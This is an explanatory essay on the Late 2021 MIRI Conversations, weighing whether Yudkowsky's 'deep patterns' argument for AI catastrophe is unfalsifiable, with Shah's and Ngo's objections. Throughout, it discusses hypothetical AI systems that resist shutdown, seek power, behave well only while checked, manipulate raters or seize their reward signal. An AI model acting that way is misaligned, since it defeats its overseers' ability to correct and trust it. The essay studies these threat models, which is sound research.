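# Is Yudkowsky's "deep patterns" argument unfalsifiable? Shah's objection and the replies

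## What Yudkowsky means by deep and shallow patterns

AI alignment means making AI systems pursue the goals that their makers or users want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has written about the problem since the early 2000s, thinks it is extremely difficult and expects failure to end in human extinction. One of his arguments is that an AI capable of hard enough work will by default use simple and very general methods, which he calls deep patterns, and that these methods would work equally well for seizing control of the world. Critics have replied that this explains what such an AI could do but not why its goals would be bad, that the theory behind the argument has made no predictions anyone could check, and that the argument is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation could count against it. How far they are right depends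 largely on what a deep pattern is.

Yudkowsky set out the argument in debates on Discord, beginning on 5 September 2021. MIRI published the logs between November 2021 and March 2022 as the Late 2021 MIRI Conversations. His first opponent was Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher more hopeful than Yudkowsky. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, moderated and wrote long summaries. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who also wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*, took over the questioning in November.

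The first log, from the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, opens with a request that nobody summarise it by saying what Yudkowsky's main idea is. Yudkowsky explained that he chooses his points by where the other person is stuck, so a different opponent would have heard a different argument. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* begins with a newsletter draft in which Shah had still written "His main argument", and Yudkowsky asked him to change it. Yudkowsky made the deep-patterns argument in reply to particular questioners in the autumn of 2021. Refuting it would remove one of his reasons for pessimism, but he has others.

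### Memorised tricks and general methods

Ngo opened with the hopeful suggestion that an AI might become far better than any human at proving theorems and still have no goals about the world outside mathematics. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could already do some reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 was a complicated case. He said that it worked through the interaction of "tons and tons of memorized shallow patterns", and that natural selection had not built humans to work that way.

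A shallow pattern, in this sense, is a regularity that a system has memorised. It works near the training examples, so a system that relies on such regularities needs a great many of them. Later in the same conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky roughly agreed that a system's patterns are shallow if it fails on examples mildly outside its training data. For example, a model might know the product 27 × 18 but be unable to give the area of a rectangle 27 metres by 18. Yudkowsky wanted to say that this would not surprise him in GPT-4, which did not yet exist, but he took it back in the same sentence because Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, had already shown that the two questions were closely related. So the test can produce evidence against his view, at least in small cases. But neither man said how far outside the data "mildly" is, and a system could pass at one distance and fail at another.

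A deep pattern is a simple, general way of solving problems that carries over to unfamiliar domains. Yudkowsky gave no formal definition. He said that people probably need homework exercises to grasp the idea, and that he had not worked out which ones to set. Instead he gave examples, chiefly the human species. Natural selection worked on ancestors who chipped flint handaxes and schemed against one another on the savanna. None of them left more offspring by understanding nuclear physics, yet their descendants build nuclear power plants. He remarked that humans have a visual cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", yet they design cars. Beavers, by contrast, build dams with specialised abilities that do not extend to much else. He inferred that chipping handaxes and outwitting rivals well enough already required something that designing a reactor also requires. He returned to these examples when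 he and Shah discussed whether a model trained only on text could learn deep patterns. He said that spatial reasoning in mammals, handaxe-chipping in hominids and Lego play in humans form a gradual path to "deep patterns for causal investigation and engineering", and he doubted that text alone offered such a path.

Ngo asked why gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting its parameters step by step to reduce its error, should produce anything of the kind. Yudkowsky answered that some problems are hard because they contain many subproblems. A search could find a separate trick for each subproblem or a set of overlapping methods that works for all of them, and he expects many kinds of search to find the overlapping methods sooner. This is an argument from plausibility based on two cases, natural selection and the humans it produced, and he has said that there are no others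 to go on.

Yudkowsky thought a mind made of shallow patterns might still achieve some impressive feats, such as proving the ABC conjecture, a famous statement about whole numbers, if it had enough memory and searched deeply enough. The tasks he had in mind were far more demanding. He believes that whoever first builds a very powerful AI must use it to stop everyone else from building one that destroys the world. His stock example of a sufficient act is releasing self-replicating nanomachines that melt every advanced computer chip of the relevant kind. He chose it to show the level of power required, and said he did not plan to do it. In a later exchange with Ngo, he granted that what GPT-3 had achieved by shallow memorisation was some evidence for a rival view.

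The line between shallow and deep may be a matter of degree. Soares expected a "phase shift", after which AI systems would make qualitatively different and more dangerous plans, while Shah expected the heuristics to become less shallow gradually. If Shah is right, there will often be no yes-or-no answer to whether a system contains deep patterns, which makes the theory harder to check.

Yudkowsky also calls his own understanding of intelligence deep, but there he means a theorist's knowledge of the cause behind a regularity. This knowledge allows him to say what will not work, just as a physicist can reject a perpetual motion machine without inspecting the gears. An AI could contain deep patterns even if nobody had deep knowledge of them. When Ngo asked what the theory had predicted in advance, he was asking for grounds to believe that Yudkowsky has this knowledge.

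### Red cars and blue cars

Ngo hoped that developers could train an AI to do science without giving it the abilities it would need to take over the world. Yudkowsky compared this to training a system to drive red cars. A system that learns to do this well can also drive blue cars, or could after a small change, because steering and braking don't depend on the paint. Developers can try to make the system refuse to drive blue cars, but leaving blue cars out of its training won't make it unable to drive them.

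Yudkowsky narrowed the claim as the debate went on. He argued that the first system gradient descent finds that drives red cars well will probably drive blue cars well too, even if it has never driven one. He accepted that somebody could in principle build a system that drives red cars but can't drive blue ones.

The car example is a very clear illustration but weak evidence, because everyone already knows that paint doesn't affect driving, while the dispute is about whether designing nanomachines and manipulating people are as closely related as driving red cars and driving blue ones. Ngo and Yudkowsky came close to discussing this problem. Yudkowsky said that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily a mind could have one without the other. Ngo replied that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people who don't know the mechanisms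 lump different abilities together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or the separate brain areas behind them, would be much more likely to assume that any mind should both see and hear.

### Search and coherence

Yudkowsky thinks proving theorems and conquering the world have consequentialism in common. In this debate, the word means choosing actions by searching for those that lead to a given outcome, not the ethical theory. In his most abstract description, a system searches through a set of states for an *x* that makes *S*(*R*(*x*)) high, where *R* gives the result of *x* and *S* scores that result. The same search can be used for different subjects. For a chess program, *x* is a move, *R* gives the position that follows, and *S* rates the chances of winning. For a company, *x* might be a business plan and *S* the profit.

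Yudkowsky illustrated the advantage of such a search with bureaucracy. A goal can be short, but achieving it in a complicated world takes complicated behaviour. Anyone who wants to replace the search with a book of regulations must write a line for every situation, giving the action to take. With only twenty yes-or-no observations, a complete book has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, lines. A system that can model the world and search does not need the book. This is perhaps the plainest example of the contrast between deep and shallow patterns, where the rulebook is the pile of shallow ones.

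The search need not be explicit. A cat does not reason about consequences in words, yet it tends to catch the mouse whichever way the mouse runs. Past successes and failures have adjusted many small parts of its brain in the same direction. Yudkowsky told Ngo to look at the work rather than the engine that does it. Ngo proposed a planner that only solves hypothetical problems and never acts. Yudkowsky thought it might be somewhat safer, but pointed out that someone could turn it into the dangerous version just by giving it the actual world as its hypothetical.

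Plans fail when their parts work against each other, and Yudkowsky connects this to coherence. An agent is coherent, as expected utility theory requires, if nobody can exploit its preferences and beliefs for a sure loss. The money pump is the standard way to show what goes wrong without coherence. In his 14 September conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky suggested that people practice by taking agents whose choices seem to violate the theory and working out how to pump money from them, a few dozen times over.

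Take an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that will pay one dollar for any swap it prefers. It starts with A.

- A trader offers C in exchange for A and a dollar. The agent prefers C to A, so it pays.
- The trader offers B for C and a dollar. The agent prefers B to C, so it pays.
- The trader offers A for B and a dollar. The agent prefers A to B, so it pays.

The agent now holds A again but is three dollars poorer, and it loses another three dollars each time the cycle repeats. No utility function *u* can represent its preferences, because *u*(A) > *u*(B) > *u*(C) > *u*(A) would make *u*(A) greater than itself. An agent with a consistent ranking can't be exploited this way. Expected utility theory adds further conditions to deal with uncertainty. An agent that meets them acts as if it chose the action *a* with the highest value of Σ *p*(*o* | *a*) · *u*(*o*), the sum of each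 outcome's utility multiplied by its probability given the action.

Yudkowsky counts this as a deep pattern because the loss and the fix stay the same whether A, B and C are apples, chess positions or hours in a laboratory. He argued that training need not include any explicit reference to utility. If it removes one wasteful habit after another, the behaviour that remains will come closer to what the theory describes. Because the pattern is so simple, it can carry over between situations that are only weakly similar, as when creatures that evolved to run around the savanna also went to the Moon.

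The pump itself shows only that an agent with circular preferences loses money to a trader who knows about them and keeps making offers. Whether training exposes an AI to enough such situations is an empirical question, and an agent could also protect itself more crudely, by declining to trade. More important for what follows, an agent that ranks A above B above C is exactly as safe from the pump as one that ranks C first. Soares made the same point with the image of a laser, in which all the light lines up: the theorems suggest that a working plan must be aligned in *some* direction, but not which one.

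### The argument in steps

Put together from Yudkowsky's answers to Ngo and Shah, the argument runs:

1. Very hard tasks need deep patterns, because memorised shallow ones do not suffice. *(ability)*
2. Training an AI for such tasks finds deep patterns. *(ability)*
3. Deep patterns generalise far beyond the training tasks, to dangerous ones among others. *(ability)*
4. The goals that the makers wanted do not generalise as far, and neither does corrigibility, the property of accepting correction or shutdown even when the makers have built the AI with mistakes. *(goals)*
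5. So catastrophe is the default. *(from both together)*

The handaxes, the cars and the money pump all support the first three premises. Shah objected to the fourth, arguing that the patterns explain ability and not goals, and he used the car comparison to make his case. Yudkowsky had said that the tasks on which humans can safely check an AI's work are very far from the tasks that matter. Shah answered that Yudkowsky would rightly reject such reasoning about cars, since training a robot only on blue cars doesn't make it bad at driving red ones. Distance alone therefore does not show that good behaviour will fail to carry over. Yudkowsky accepted that things can generalise a long way. He and Shah then pinned down his worry as an asymmetry: "I expect the optimization to generalize and the corrigibility to fail".

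He and Soares gave several reasons for expecting it. One is again natural selection, which optimised humans very hard for a single simple criterion, the spread of their genes. Humans ended up with no explicit desire for that, but they want things that went along with it in the ancestral environment. Soares added that the problems developers train an AI on can be solved with methods useful across many domains, so training continually reinforces those methods. He said the particular values people want an AI to pursue are not implicit in those problems and have no simple boundary.

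They thought corrigibility was harder still, because it runs against coherence. A plan that reliably reaches a distant target must correct for obstacles, as a beam must be refocused in fog and redirected around mirrors. A human reaching for the off switch is another obstacle to the plan. The AI's developers therefore want a plan that overcomes every kind of interference except their own. MIRI had looked for a version of expected utility theory under which an AI would let people shut it down without also trying to make them do so, and had not found one. That failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but other researchers cannot easily weigh this evidence, because it consists largely of proposals that people raised and rejected at workshops.

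The argument for catastrophe also depends on a claim Shah supplied in his summary, that an AI with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gain power because both help it achieve that goal. Shah's draft then concluded that people should expect an existential catastrophe unless they find a way to constrain the goals that plans aim for. Yudkowsky objected that this ruled out other possible solutions, and asked Shah to say "by default" instead.

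He made corrections of this kind throughout. When Ngo wrote that an AI able to do such difficult tasks "will need to" search in a general way, the two went back over the wording, because in Yudkowsky's view very little is necessary across all possible designs. His claims are about what developers will probably build first, using methods like today's and with little time. He also described in advance a possible exception to the first premise, a system that could engineer nanomachines using countless shallow patterns without ever learning enough to understand the wider picture with humans in it. He called this one of the more plausible "miracles" but did not expect it. The hedges make the argument more credible but also harder to refute. A single AI that did such work with shallow patterns alone would disprove the first premise as listed, but would be only some evidence against the "by default"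 version.

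## Shah's objection: the patterns explain ability, not goals

By the end of their conversation on 13 November 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky agreed on most of what a very powerful AI would be able to do. Shah granted that an AI capable of the acts Yudkowsky had in mind would have abilities that generalise and would know a lot about the real world. He was willing to assume that it would plan, working backwards from a target and forwards from what it already had. He also granted that such abilities could cause an existential catastrophe, at least in a world with only one such AI, and none of his arguments relied on making the AI unable to cause one. He asked why the AI would use these abilities to pursue a misaligned goal, meaning one that differs from what its makers or users want.

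Shah said that when he asked this, people often answered that deep patterns, given a misaligned goal, would obviously produce a plan to kill the humans in the way. "This of course doesn't work since it's a circular argument", he wrote. The answer assumes the misaligned goal, which is what he had asked about.

For example, earlier the same day the two discussed a scaled-up MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns to play games without being given the rules. Yudkowsky said it would remove humans for the same reason it stomps on a Goomba, a walking enemy in *Super Mario Bros*: it has some goal and the Goomba is in the way. Shah agreed, assuming the goal was misaligned, and asked which misaligned goal it was and how training had produced it. Yudkowsky thought this would be very hard to guess, just as it would have been hard to guess what humans would be like knowing only that natural selection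 favours the spread of genes. Shah accepted that people could be in danger even if they had no concrete story.

Soares had already conceded Shah's distinction. On 7 November, Shah asked whether a much smarter human could write a plan to help an alien civilisation while remaining open to the aliens' corrections. Soares said he would be capable of helping them but not motivated to. Shah concluded that the danger requires a badly motivated planner, and Soares replied that "aiming the powerful optimizer is the hard bit". The MIRI side thinks that deep patterns also work against corrigibility. But Yudkowsky said that an AI with the right goal would not need to be corrigible, so the argument about corrigibility explains only why a wrong goal would be hard to correct, not why the goal would be wrong.

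Shah alleged here only that the argument is circular, which is a different fault from being unfalsifiable. A circular argument uses its conclusion as a premise, but the conclusion may still be true and even easy to check. An independent reason to expect a misaligned goal would fix the circularity, but it would not make an unfalsifiable theory testable.

Shah also didn't say that AI would be safe. One proposal was to train an AI on human judgements in settings where it is too weak to do damage, and hope that the good behaviour carries over. He called this "neither confidently safe nor confidently unsafe". Yudkowsky's confidence puzzled him. The uncharitable explanation, which he said he didn't believe, was a "Murphy bias", the assumption that the worst will happen unless somebody has an ironclad argument for safety. Yudkowsky replied by comparing the problem to building rockets. The strains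 in a rocket are large compared with the strength of its materials, so when an engineer makes a mistake, the steel rarely turns out to be stronger than expected. This is a good reason to expect trouble if an AI's goal must be right in every detail, but Shah thought there was a real chance that, without much effort, the goal would be good enough to avoid catastrophe.

He then offered four arguments for misaligned goals that are not circular. He said he understood them, but not that he agreed with them:

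1. Only a tiny fraction of goals are aligned.
2. The feedback people give is unlikely to express the right goal, and even small errors are fatal.
3. Many misaligned goals fit even good feedback, since an AI might behave well until it is able to turn on its makers.
4. Humans, the one example of strategically aware intelligence, are misaligned with the process that created them.

The first is weak without an account of how training selects goals. Only a tiny fraction of possible programs play good chess, yet training finds them.

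### Yudkowsky's written answer

Yudkowsky had run out of energy and was unhappy that the published conversations would end with a major question unanswered. He later wrote a reply giving two broad classes of reasons.

The first concerns the gap between what training rewards and the outcomes the trained system pursues. Training improves a score, such as accuracy in predicting text. If the result is a system that searches for ways to reach outcomes, those outcomes need only have coincided with a good score in that environment and at that level of ability. When the system's abilities later extend far beyond the training examples, Yudkowsky expects the search to keep working long after the outcomes have stopped matching a good score. He again cited humans and their genetic fitness as the precedent.

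On 13 November, he had sketched how this might happen. A small text predictor might have 66 separate desires that add up to good prediction. As it grows, these desires could merge into a single goal other than prediction, which it could best achieve by transforming the universe. It would then predict well on purpose for as long as it expected people to check.

Yudkowsky's other class of reasons applies even if training instils its objective perfectly, in which case "the fact that it was perfectly targeted would kill you". Suppose people watch videos of events and rate how desirable they are. People make systematic errors, such as treating losses differently from equal gains, so the ratings record what error-prone brains produce when shown the videos, not what is good. More data won't help the AI, because the errors are part of what it is trained to learn. If it tests a way of manipulating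 the raters and the rating goes up, it has correctly learned that manipulation scores well. It would score higher still by bypassing the raters and seizing control of the signal.

This removes the circularity, because each part infers a misaligned goal from a claim about training instead of assuming one. But the argument now relies much less on deep patterns, which appear only in the claim that the search generalises further than its match with the training objective. Yudkowsky agreed that if somebody could specify the right goal and make a powerful optimiser pursue it at any level of ability, "then you'd be home free, sure". That optimiser would contain the same deep patterns. These patterns make a wrong goal catastrophic, but the case for expecting a wrong goal rests on how training works.

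Claims about training are easier to test than claims about the nature of intelligence. Yudkowsky suggested an experiment. He hoped that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, could train a model to recognise nonviolence in GPT-3's outputs, then change the outputs enough to reveal what the model had learned instead. He wasn't sure he expected to be that lucky.

Most of the support for the first part of Yudkowsky's answer comes from a single case, human evolution. The second part needs no precedent, because human judgement has well-known biases, but most biases are not lethal. An AI that copied people's exaggerated fear of losses, for example, might just be too cautious. The lethal case is an AI that treats the rating itself as its goal and is powerful enough to manipulate the people giving it. Yudkowsky's answer does not show that training on ratings usually produces such an AI. The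 two parts are also close to the fourth and second arguments on Shah's list, respectively, though Yudkowsky spells out the mechanism. Shah had already said that he understood those arguments, and they had not made him confident of doom.

### Could the right goal carry over?

The log contains no reply from Shah to the written answer, but he had already explained why he doubted that the intended goal must fail to generalise. On 6 November he said he would not be hugely shocked if what people want were "natural" enough for an AI to pick it up from safe training tasks alone. He disputed Soares's claim that such tasks do not contain human values, arguing that predicting internet text involves a lot of them and that training on human feedback is not very far removed from them.

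A week later he went further and asked whether it would be so shocking if gradient descent connected an AI's goals to human concepts in the right way. He did not expect this of GPT-3, but he thought a much more capable AI would already understand those concepts from its early training on text. If he is right, the comparison with evolution is weaker. Early humans had no concept of genetic fitness for natural selection to attach a desire to, but an AI trained on text might have learned what people want before anyone tried to make it care.

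Shah suggested that the AI might learn the function that generates the feedback, closely enough for the inaccuracies not to matter. Yudkowsky's second point is still a problem for this suggestion as stated, because that function includes the raters' mistakes. To be safe, the AI would have to learn what the raters were trying to judge without also learning their mistakes. Yudkowsky said he had proposed something like this around 2001 and had never found a reliable way to do it.

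Shah also hoped for better raters, namely humans assisted by AI. In one scheme, called debate, two copies of a neural network answer a question and argue about it, and a human judge rewards the better answer. The questions start with theorems and matters of fact and become harder. Shah recognized that an AI might still know about its own misconduct when its supervisors did not, just as a student can plagiarize without a smarter teacher noticing, but he thought research could solve this. Yudkowsky "flatly" disbelieved the whole scheme. First, he doubted that text alone could teach deep patterns, at least before another kind of AI ended the world. That objection is about ability, so it does not answer Shah's question about goals.

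### The twitching robot

Shah had already separated ability from goals in a 2018 post, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. He disputed the inference that a very intelligent AI will be coherent, will therefore maximise expected utility, and will therefore pursue goals in the way that makes AI dangerous. He accepted that such an AI would look to humans like a maximiser of expected utility, but argued that they could infer nothing about its behaviour from this.

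Take any agent, and let *h* be the whole history of the world up to some moment and *a* an action. Define

*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the agent would do *a* after *h*, and 0 otherwise.

The agent scores 1 at every step, and anything that behaves differently scores less. So every agent perfectly maximises some utility function.

Shah's example is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it can either twitch or keep still at each of three steps, and a utility function gives one point per twitch. Twitching every time earns 3 points and the other seven possible sequences earn at most 2, so the robot maximises expected utility perfectly. A robot that seizes a power station also maximises a utility function built to fit its behaviour. Knowing only that a robot maximises the expected value of some utility function therefore doesn't tell us which of these robots it is.

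This comes closer to a charge of unfalsifiability than anything Shah said about goals in 2021. If the utility function can be anything, no behaviour could count against the claim that an AI maximises expected utility. Even the victim of a money pump might enjoy the cycle of trades. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up in the same place with less money, but nobody thinks the airline has exploited an irrational preference.

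Shah agreed that nobody would build the twitching robot. But that is a fact about the people who build AI, so an argument that relies on it doesn't rest on coherence alone. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* replies that Shah's reasoning is technically sound but misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One way to make that connection is to say that the claim was always only about *simple* utility functions over *outcomes*.

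Requiring a simple utility function rules out another of Shah's examples, an agent that follows a randomly generated list of actions, one for every possible history. Its utility function has to contain the entire list, with a 1 assigned to each listed action. Like Yudkowsky's million-line book of regulations, it predicts nothing that isn't already written in it. A chess program's utility function can be as short as "win", which helps to predict its moves in positions nobody has seen before.

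The twitching robot passes that test, because "one point per twitch" is simple too. Ruling it out requires utility to depend on what happens in the world and not on the agent's own actions as such. An AI that wanted the world to contain as many twitches as possible would have reason to protect its motors and secure a power supply. Shah's robot does neither, and if it breaks down and lies still, his construction can assign maximum utility to that as well.

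With both restrictions the claim can be false, since an AI that kept giving up resources to cycle through the same outcomes would count against it. But the argument must now also assume that an AI will care about outcomes, which the theorem does not show. Training could lead an AI to care about them, because developers reward results and, as Yudkowsky had told Ngo, training gradually removes wasteful habits. By 2021 Shah largely agreed with this. He wrote of his "violent agreement" that plans with a very large impact require consequentialist reasoning. In 2018 he had granted that an AI with an explicitly represented utility function would usually be goal-directed, since such a function must be fairly simple.

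Grace argues that coherence matters even without a strict proof, because it can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. Whether an agent is coherent also depends on what it actually prefers, not just on whether some set of preferences would fit its actions. Grace imagines an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for morning classes, and then saves $1 by restricting it to evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that excludes the classes. Some utility function fits all these choices, but if the assistant really wants its user to have money and a good membership, it has reason to change. Grace guesses that such changes tend to make agents more goal-directed. The pressure may be weak, since humans are still incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. And an AI that began by caring about clicks would probably get better at pursuing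 clicks, so the process tends to sharpen whatever goal the agent started with.

Restricting the claim to simple functions over outcomes also doesn't determine which outcomes the AI will want. But simplicity might help Yudkowsky in another way. If an AI's goal is likely to be simple, and what people want is complicated, the two will probably differ. This argument is not circular, and Shah had considered something like it. He replied that a superintelligence will certainly know about human values, so pointing to them should not take many more bits of information, even if describing them in full would.

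## Must a general theory of intelligence make advance predictions?

Two months before Shah asked where a misaligned goal would come from, Ngo asked the more basic question of what Yudkowsky's theory had successfully predicted. He raised it when the two resumed their debate on 14 September 2021. He wanted advance predictions, meaning claims that somebody states about an observation before making it. He asked in particular about expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky uses to describe how a coherent planner behaves, and whether its successes in economics were important evidence for it or there was something better.

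Yudkowsky thought the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence than anything in economics, because creatures that had evolved on the savanna reached the Moon. But nobody had used expected utility theory to predict a Moon landing from the habits of early hominids, so Ngo asked again for an advance prediction.

He insisted on advance predictions because people often find a theory that closely matches the known facts, then greatly overestimate how strongly those facts support it. He thought falsifiable predictions were almost the only reliable protection against this mistake. He also thought it would be very strange if a theory had such strong implications for things nobody can check yet but none for things people can check.

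Yudkowsky replied that the theory makes plenty of predictions, but that they are already common sense. For example, people want some things more than others, and if a regulation stops somebody from making money, that person looks for a way around it. He compared this to evolutionary psychology, which predicts that humans will enjoy orgasms. Organisms might have wanted to roll down hills instead, even if a sceptic calls the prediction too obvious to count. Yudkowsky is right that a familiar fact can support a theory, provided the fact would be less likely if the theory were false. Ngo accepted that fitting old data matters, but he worried that the person doing the fitting may think a fact follows from the theory when it doesn't.

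Yudkowsky did offer one advance prediction about AI. He said that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to put weights on outcomes and on the ways events might unfold, then roughly multiply these weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. Nobody could check this in 2021, and Ngo had asked for predictions that had already succeeded. The prediction also doesn't specify which outcomes the AI would value, which is what Shah wanted to know.

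### The self-improvement precedent

Ngo had opened that day's debate with a case in which he thought Yudkowsky had trusted an abstraction too much. Around 2008, Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI would advance. He relied heavily on the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and then uses its greater ability to improve it again. AI instead became powerful through deep learning, as researchers trained neural networks with far more computing power. Ngo suspected that consequentialism might likewise matter less than Yudkowsky expected because something else happened first.

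Yudkowsky admitted a mistake, but he described it as "a correct argument about the wrong subject matter" rather than a wrong argument about the correct subject matter. If the founders of a software company worry about how to serve a million users, but the company fails because they can't hire enough programmers to build the app, their ideas about serving a million users may still have been good. Similarly, he said, researchers who made progress by using 10,000 of Google's AI chips on a problem had found another way to get powerful AI, without refuting his ideas about self-improvement.

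Ngo answered that such an argument has a hidden premise, that nothing else will break the abstraction or make it much less relevant, and that the argument is simply incorrect once this premise is included. Yudkowsky said "Sure", and added that people should learn to state such premises out loud.

The deep-patterns argument needs the same premise. Ngo pointed out that anyone told in 2008 to expect a surprising revolution in AI should have become less confident that self-improvement would be important, even without knowing what the revolution would be. Yudkowsky thought another surprise before human-level AI was entirely possible. But he objected to counting on a surprise that would bring a particular benefit, and compared this to hoping to win the lottery because the first ball came up 37.

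Surprises can make things worse, and deep learning did bring powerful AI sooner than Yudkowsky had expected. But Ngo was arguing for less confidence, and a record of surprises supports that whether the surprises are good or bad. Yudkowsky also maintained that his original argument had not been falsified, because it had always been about how far an AI would go once it was smart enough, not about how AI would first reach human level. This is consistent, but it means the argument can't be tested until AI reaches a stage where, by his own account, losing control of it is fatal.

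### Probability theory or Newtonian gravity?

After MIRI published the debate, Yudkowsky gave a more careful defence in the public comments, and the log of his conversations with Shah opens with extracts from it. He thought Ngo was treating two very different kinds of idea as the same. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers used it to find Neptune by working out where an unseen planet would have to be. Probability theory has led to no comparable discovery. Yudkowsky had asked for a novel prediction made by the notion of probability, and Ngo had suggested most applications of the central limit theorem, which says roughly that the sum of many independent random quantities follows a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by that standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as a successful prediction, which seemed to him too easy and invalid.

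Yudkowsky gave calculus as another example. He said it would be sensible to ask Newton how he knows that the planets move as his particular equations describe, but confused to ask him for proof that calculus is powerful enough to predict the planets. In the same way, Yudkowsky said, people should ask how anyone knows that real systems end up close to the abstraction of consequentialism.

That is a better question, but the theory still has to make predictions. No observation can refute calculus, and none can refute the bare claim that an agent maximises some utility function, since one exists for any behaviour. But the claim that a trained AI will come close to being a consequentialist with goals in the outside world is empirical, and the argument for catastrophe depends on it. Newton could say exactly which quantities were position, velocity and force, and then calculate an orbit, but nobody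 in the debate could do the equivalent for a neural network.

Ngo made a similar reply. Before asking whether real systems are close to the abstraction, he needed to know whether the abstraction made sense, and he didn't have it in his head as Yudkowsky did. When Yudkowsky called some familiar fact a prediction of consequentialism, it was much as if the financier George Soros had called it a prediction of reflexivity, his theory that investors' beliefs alter the markets they are about. Reflexivity may well describe something real, but Ngo thought that, outside a few special cases, it isn't defined well enough to make predictions robustly, and a believer can find it almost anywhere. He wanted advance predictions because they help to separate "crisp abstractions from evocative metaphors", much as asking for a bet shows whether somebody is really predicting or is making up an explanation afterwards.

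In another comment he imagined someone asking him how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, given that money flows and markets can be turbulent. It would be hard to say where fluid dynamics fails here, because nobody has said what it would mean for it to be right about the economy. He called the example exaggerated, since he did think there was something important about consequentialism.

Ngo said the most reliable way to convince him would be to explain the full abstraction, and he asked for advance predictions only because that was so difficult. A theory with a precise definition and a clear rule for applying it could earn some trust before it had predicted anything new. Consequentialism had no precise definition, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher broadly sympathetic to Yudkowsky, wrote in the same discussion that he knew of no good mathematical formulation of what Yudkowsky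 seemed to mean by the word.

Yudkowsky also replied that he had already lowered his confidence to allow for the missing predictions. Someone lost in a forest, he said, has to guess which way is north and should act on the guess, though with less confidence than someone with a map. Ngo answered that he thought humanity was less lost than Yudkowsky did, so weaknesses in the theory that implied otherwise were relevant. Yudkowsky also complained that people demand advance predictions selectively. Ngo had asked him for his biggest disagreement with an essay by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, which argued that AI progress would be more gradual. Yudkowsky asked whether Ngo had also checked what detailed predictions the theories in that essay had made. The complaint may be fair, but it would be a reason to trust Christiano's theories less and would not support Yudkowsky's.

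### What would count against the theory

In his first debate with Ngo, on 5 September, Yudkowsky had already agreed that at least one kind of discovery would contradict his model. He said he would have learned "very new and very exciting facts about intelligence" if someone showed him that problems he had taken for search problems were not.

A few minutes later, Yudkowsky said there was "very very little which my model of intelligence rules out". He thought that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, people could even build a superintelligence that believes 2 + 2 = 5. The two statements are compatible, since his model is about what developers will find first and rules out hardly anything for someone with much better methods. But the discovery about search would be hard to recognise. Yudkowsky counts a cat chasing a mouse as consequentialist even though it does no explicit search,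 so a critic who examined a capable AI's internals and found no search procedure would not have refuted him. The critic would need a criterion for implicit search, which Yudkowsky hadn't given.

Wentworth tried to supply a testable prediction. Bacteria need several resources, including energy, amino acids and membrane lipids, and can often turn one into another in more than one way. He predicted that, at any given time, biologists could assign each resource a value such that the cell suppresses, or at least does not catalyse, any reaction that turns more valuable inputs into less valuable outputs.

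A simple case shows how this could fail. Suppose a cell spends one unit of energy, *E*, to turn A into B, and can turn B back into A for free. If it actively runs both reactions at once, the values must satisfy

*v*(A) + *v*(*E*) ≤ *v*(B) and *v*(B) ≤ *v*(A).

Together these give *v*(*E*) ≤ 0, so energy would have to be worthless to the cell. This is a money pump in which the cell loses energy instead of dollars. The prediction is common sense for two reactions, but common sense gives little guidance when there are hundreds, and the theory still requires a single set of values to fit them all. Wentworth also predicted that the value of a stored resource such as fat should be a weighted average of what it would be worth in the environments the organism might meet next, with the same weights for every resource.

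He knew of no results either way. He allowed for exceptions, because a cell may burn energy to hold a concentration steady or to react quickly, and his simple model leaves out the value of doing so. Where the prediction fails, he said, the cell is probably doing something useful that biologists had not understood.

This worried Adam Shimi, who was studying how alignment researchers reach their conclusions. It sounded to him as if the theory would survive even if the prediction was false. He complained that Yudkowsky and Wentworth had given no way to show their deep idea was wrong, and he wanted to know which parts of it an observation could disprove. Wentworth answered that the fallback was also a prediction, because if biologists investigated an anomaly and found no hidden purpose, that would count very heavily against expected utility theory.

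The commenter Vaniver defended this way of treating anomalies with a comparison to thermodynamics. A heat engine running between 600 and 300 kelvin can turn at most 1 − 300/600, or 50%, of the heat it absorbs into work, which is known as the Carnot limit. If someone presented an engine that seemed to reach 60%, Vaniver would assume it was drawing on an unseen energy source. He would change his mind if there were enough such engines, or if a rival theory explained both the old and the new observations.

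Physicists do reason like this, and they are justified because the limit is an exact number, so everyone can agree that 60% is an anomaly, and because engineers have long failed to beat it. Yudkowsky's theory gives no exact limit and has no comparable record. He acknowledged this in the debate, saying that if the question were one of thermodynamics, he would just reject the proposed machine and there would be no argument.

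Wentworth's prediction answers Shimi's complaint for bacteria, but confirming it would lend little support to the argument about AI. Wentworth distinguished coherence from consequentialism and thought that either could occur without the other. A bacterium could use its resources with perfect efficiency and still do no planning. A successful test would show that natural selection removes waste, but not that training gives an AI goals in the outside world, let alone bad ones.

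### Unfalsifiable compared with what?

The dispute resumed in 2024. In *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, posted on 29 May, MIRI (2024) explained how it would communicate with the public now that it was putting policy ahead of technical alignment research. Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher who put the chance of human extinction from AI below 20%, objected in the comments that MIRI's researchers rarely make novel predictions about what will happen before the catastrophe, which makes their theories appear unfalsifiable. He argued that a model good enough to justify such confidence about the catastrophe should almost certainly predict something about the years before it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later put the charge of unfalsifiability in the title of an essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*.

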